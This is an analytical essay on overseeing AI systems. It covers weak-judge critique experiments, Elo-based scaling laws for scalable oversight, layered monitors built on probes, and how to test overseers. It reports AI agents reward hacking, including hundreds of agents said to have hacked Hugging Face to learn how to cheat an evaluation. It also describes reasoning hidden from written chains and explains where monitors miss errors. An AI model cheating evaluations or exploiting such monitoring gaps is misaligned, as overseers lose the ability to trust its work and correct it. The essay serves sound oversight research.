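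Under these rules, a judge only has to settle a narrow claim, such as whether a particular counterexample refutes a particular step, and nobody has to confirm that the whole answer is correct. Marro and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing time can settle a dispute between two more powerful provers without being able to solve the problem itself.

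Marro and colleagues tested how reliably eight models judged critiques by comparing their verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, whose verdicts they treated as correct. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdicts on 95.3% of critiques. GPT-5.2 answered 97.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdicts on 94.4% of critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

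However, these figures mostly reflect how many of the critiques were valid. The study also reports F1 scores, which don't count correct rejections of bad critiques. If 95.3% of the critiques were valid, a judge that upheld every one without reading it would have an agreement rate of 95.3% and an F1 score of 0.976. GPT-3.5 has exactly these scores, and the other seven models fit the same pattern to within about 0.001. The models may not have upheld everything blindly, but they can have correctly rejected at most about one critique in twenty, so the test can't measure how well they recognise a bad one. In the main experiment, unanimous panels upheld 566 critiques and rejected 10.

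Several features of the set-up probably made valid critiques so common. Four of the eight models got more than half of the questions wrong, so there was often a real error to find. Each critic reviewed its own critique up to five times before submitting it. The model being critiqued could also concede during the debate, which left the judges little to decide.

GPT-3.5 could misjudge a critique even when the model being criticized admitted its mistake. In one published dispute, that model's answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The other judges upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 ruled against it on the grounds that the answerer had acknowledged its errors.

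Marro and colleagues also found that their rankings of the models hardly changed when weak models replaced people as the final judges. But people judged only 44 disputes about answers, out of the 1,897 results used for the rankings. If the models took over only those disputes, even a careless judge could not have changed the rankings much.

The experiment supports having a capable critic search for flaws and a much weaker model, or a person, confirm them. This arrangement misses any error that the critic fails to report. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers without objection, and nobody had to examine those further.

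To estimate how many wrong answers survived, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare surviving answers to the same question. It found 160 of 3,779 pairs incompatible (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The researchers see this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. But two answers with the same mistake are compatible, and strong models share many mistakes, so this comparison could miss the errors that matter most.

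The study also gave each model one score for answering questions and another for writing hard questions and finding errors. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69, though with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Because the second score combines two skills, it doesn't measure error-finding alone.

### How large a gap an overseer can bridge

Scalable oversight is the use of weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) treats it as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and asks how the chance of success depends on the ability of each. The players have Elo scores, as in chess. A player who leads by *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 76% for a 200-point lead.

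In this model, a player's score at the oversight game stays flat while the player is too weak to do the task at all, then rises in a straight line with its general capability, and levels off once it does the task as well as possible. A higher place on a general leaderboard therefore means better oversight only when the overseer is between the two flat sections. Engels first checked the model on a version of the simple game Nim, then fitted it to four oversight games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

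Oversight can get worse even as the overseer improves, because the slopes for the two sides can differ. Suppose an overseer gains 50 points at the game for every 100 points of general capability, while the system it oversees gains 100. If they start level and both gain 400 points of general capability, the overseer ends up 200 points behind at the game, and its chance of success drops from 50% to 24%.

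One proposed answer is to go up in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable, that the final system is 600 points more capable than the first overseer, and that every step has to succeed. A single step succeeds 24% of the time. With two steps of 300 points, each succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. Three steps raise the overall success rate to 44%, but a fourth lowers it to 43%. Engels derives the best number of steps under various conditions.

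Such calculations are useful mainly for seeing what success depends on. They treat the steps as independent, but if an overseer wrongly approves a model at one step, that model may be a worse or less honest overseer at the next. Games also have clear winners, while in ordinary work nobody may ever learn that the overseer missed something.

### Best and consistent performance

Capability tests often measure what a model can do at its best, whereas an overseer has to do well every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam.

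The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. But when a model had to answer every repeat and every variant in a group correctly, these five averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The researchers built the test from prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Most of the prompts test reading or reasoning rather than checking. Still, an overseer that misreads a picture can't judge a claim about it, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, which is a concern for anyone who wants a model to check charts or monitor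 what an agent does on a screen.

Small failure rates add up in long checks. If a verifier judges each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance of judging all 100 steps of a 100-step solution correctly.

Repeated tests also show whether an overseer misses the same flaws each time or different ones. Two overseers might each catch 90% of flaws on average, but one always misses the same flaw in ten, while the other has a 90% chance of catching any flaw on each run. Running the second overseer twice cuts its misses from 10% to 1%, while running the first one twice changes nothing. Because both have the same average score, a test should present each flaw several times, in slightly different forms, to tell them apart.

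### How developers oversee their own models

Developers already use models to monitor other models inside their companies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. The first layer is a set of probes that read a model's internal activity. The next layers are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond, aiming to intervene before an incident escalates.

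Layered oversight saves money because the expensive layers only have to check a small share of cases. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a cheap probe flags 95 of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. If the next layer sees only what the probe flags, it examines about 10,100 actions instead of a million. If it then confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones, people receive about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms.

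The five harmful actions the probe missed never reach the stronger layers, so even a perfect reviewer in the second layer could not raise the detection rate above 95%. In a system like this, replacing the reviewer with the most capable model available may help less than improving the probe or sending the reviewer a random sample of actions the probe didn't flag.

How well an overseer checks a model also depends on what it can see. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at Anthropic have become more concerned about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6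 Sol. If the written reasoning omits the step where something went wrong, using a more capable overseer to read it won't necessarily help.

This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety work that can have an impact immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey says the same concern makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy these monitors.

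Probes like these also weaken the assumption that a good overseer must be a good generator, since a probe can't write a program or solve a problem. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. It cites as an example a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

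A reviewer who sees only the finished work might not be able to detect cheating, because a model that cheats can produce the same answer as one that works honestly. A probe of the model's internals might detect it, but a probe finds only the kind of problem it was built to find, so it may miss an honest mistake. Building a probe also requires access to those internals, which customers who use a model over the internet generally don't have.

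### Testing an overseer before relying on it

Since capability scores don't settle the choice, a team has to test its candidates at overseeing. The simplest way is to plant a flaw in a copy of each of several sound pieces of work, then give the overseer both versions in random order. Its verdicts on the flawed versions give the TNR, and its verdicts on the sound ones give the true positive rate (TPR), which exposes an overseer that rejects everything. Many studies of checking include only one kind of work. Blain and Noiseux, for example, had models review only vulnerable programs.

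Tests with planted flaws are easy to build because the right verdict is already known. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than the mistakes a strong generator makes naturally, so a test should also include real errors, such as bugs found only after someone had approved the work. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Comparing a monitor's alerts with problems that staff reported is a weaker test, because it misses problems that neither the monitor nor the staff noticed.

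The test should also match the overseer's job. If the overseer will have to notice flaws unprompted, the test prompt shouldn't mention flaws. If it will be able to run code or open other files, the test should allow that too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly says that results from fixed tests of models' behaviour may not hold in real use, and the company combines these tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

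A perfect score is strong evidence of a low miss rate only if the test is large. An overseer that misses 3% of flaws still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 flaws planted in a test, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with the same confidence takes about 300 planted flaws. The same arithmetic applies to audits. If people check a random 300 of the 10,000 outputs an overseer has approved and find nothing wrong, about 100 of the rest could still be flawed.

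Expert labour is the main expense when the errors are natural. In Pandit and colleagues' test, a first reading of each solution averaged 90 minutes, or 300 hours for 200 solutions, not counting three rounds of review. Marro and colleagues needed about 90 hours of human work to settle 186 disputed claims, or about 29 minutes each. The two studies used different material, and the second let people use language models for help, but the difference is what we would expect if confirming a reported flaw takes less time than searching for one. Having a model report possible flaws first could therefore make labelling cheaper, although people would still have to search some of the work themselves to find what the model missed.

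Once a team knows both rates, the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For example, we can apply the rates that Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and Claude Opus 4.8 to 100 proofs.

| Overseer | Flawed proofs missed, if 15 are flawed | Sound proofs rejected, if 15 are flawed | Flawed proofs missed, if 40 are flawed | Sound proofs rejected, if 40 are flawed |
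|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 2.2 |

If 15 of the proofs are flawed, GPT-5.5 misses about 5 fewer than Opus 4.8 but rejects about 15 more sound ones. It is the better choice only if missing a flawed proof is at least 2.8 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If 40 are flawed, it is better as long as missing a flawed proof is at least three quarters as bad as rejecting a sound one. This assumes that the error rates are the same for both generators, which is doubtful.

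A team can also change an overseer's strictness. Asking for more findings, or accepting work only if several verdicts are all positive, usually catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. If a candidate seems too lenient, adjusting its prompt and testing it again may be better than dropping it.

### What the remedies are worth

Adding explicit criteria takes the least work of any improvement, because one person can write a rubric or marking scheme that an overseer then uses thousands of times. There is good evidence that criteria help with graded work such as proofs that earn partial credit, where marking schemes brought models' marks much closer to experts'. The evidence is weaker for finding subtle errors, and a list of criteria can't cover faults that its author didn't think of. Instructions can also do harm. When Lai and Huang told models to verify a news passage first, the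 models accepted more false passages as true. A new rubric or prompt therefore needs the same test as a new overseer.

Adding a verifier from another family roughly doubles the cost of checking. This makes sense where a model would otherwise judge its own work, since cross-family checks usually add more than self-checks. But a second frontier model adds much less than an independent second opinion would. In Hossain and colleagues' test, when one of three frontier models was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, so comparing their verdicts would reveal only around 40% of the first model's mistakes. A second verifier may be most useful for choosing which cases people review. They can examine the cases where the two verifiers disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

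Machine-checked proofs give the strongest assurance, and the checker needs no general ability at all. The hard part is writing the proof.

Capable models can now help write proofs that a simple program can check. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. In this case, a model's skill at producing content does improve checking.

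A proof gives assurance only about the property it proves. For example, it might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still crash on larger inputs, or give wrong results without crashing. Marro and colleagues describe formal verification as powerful but limited to certain fields, since many tasks have only an informal or partial specification.

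An overseer therefore still has to choose which property to prove. A proof could show that the online shop's refund code never crashes, even though the code pays back £55 on a £50 order. To catch that mistake, someone would have to think to require that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid.
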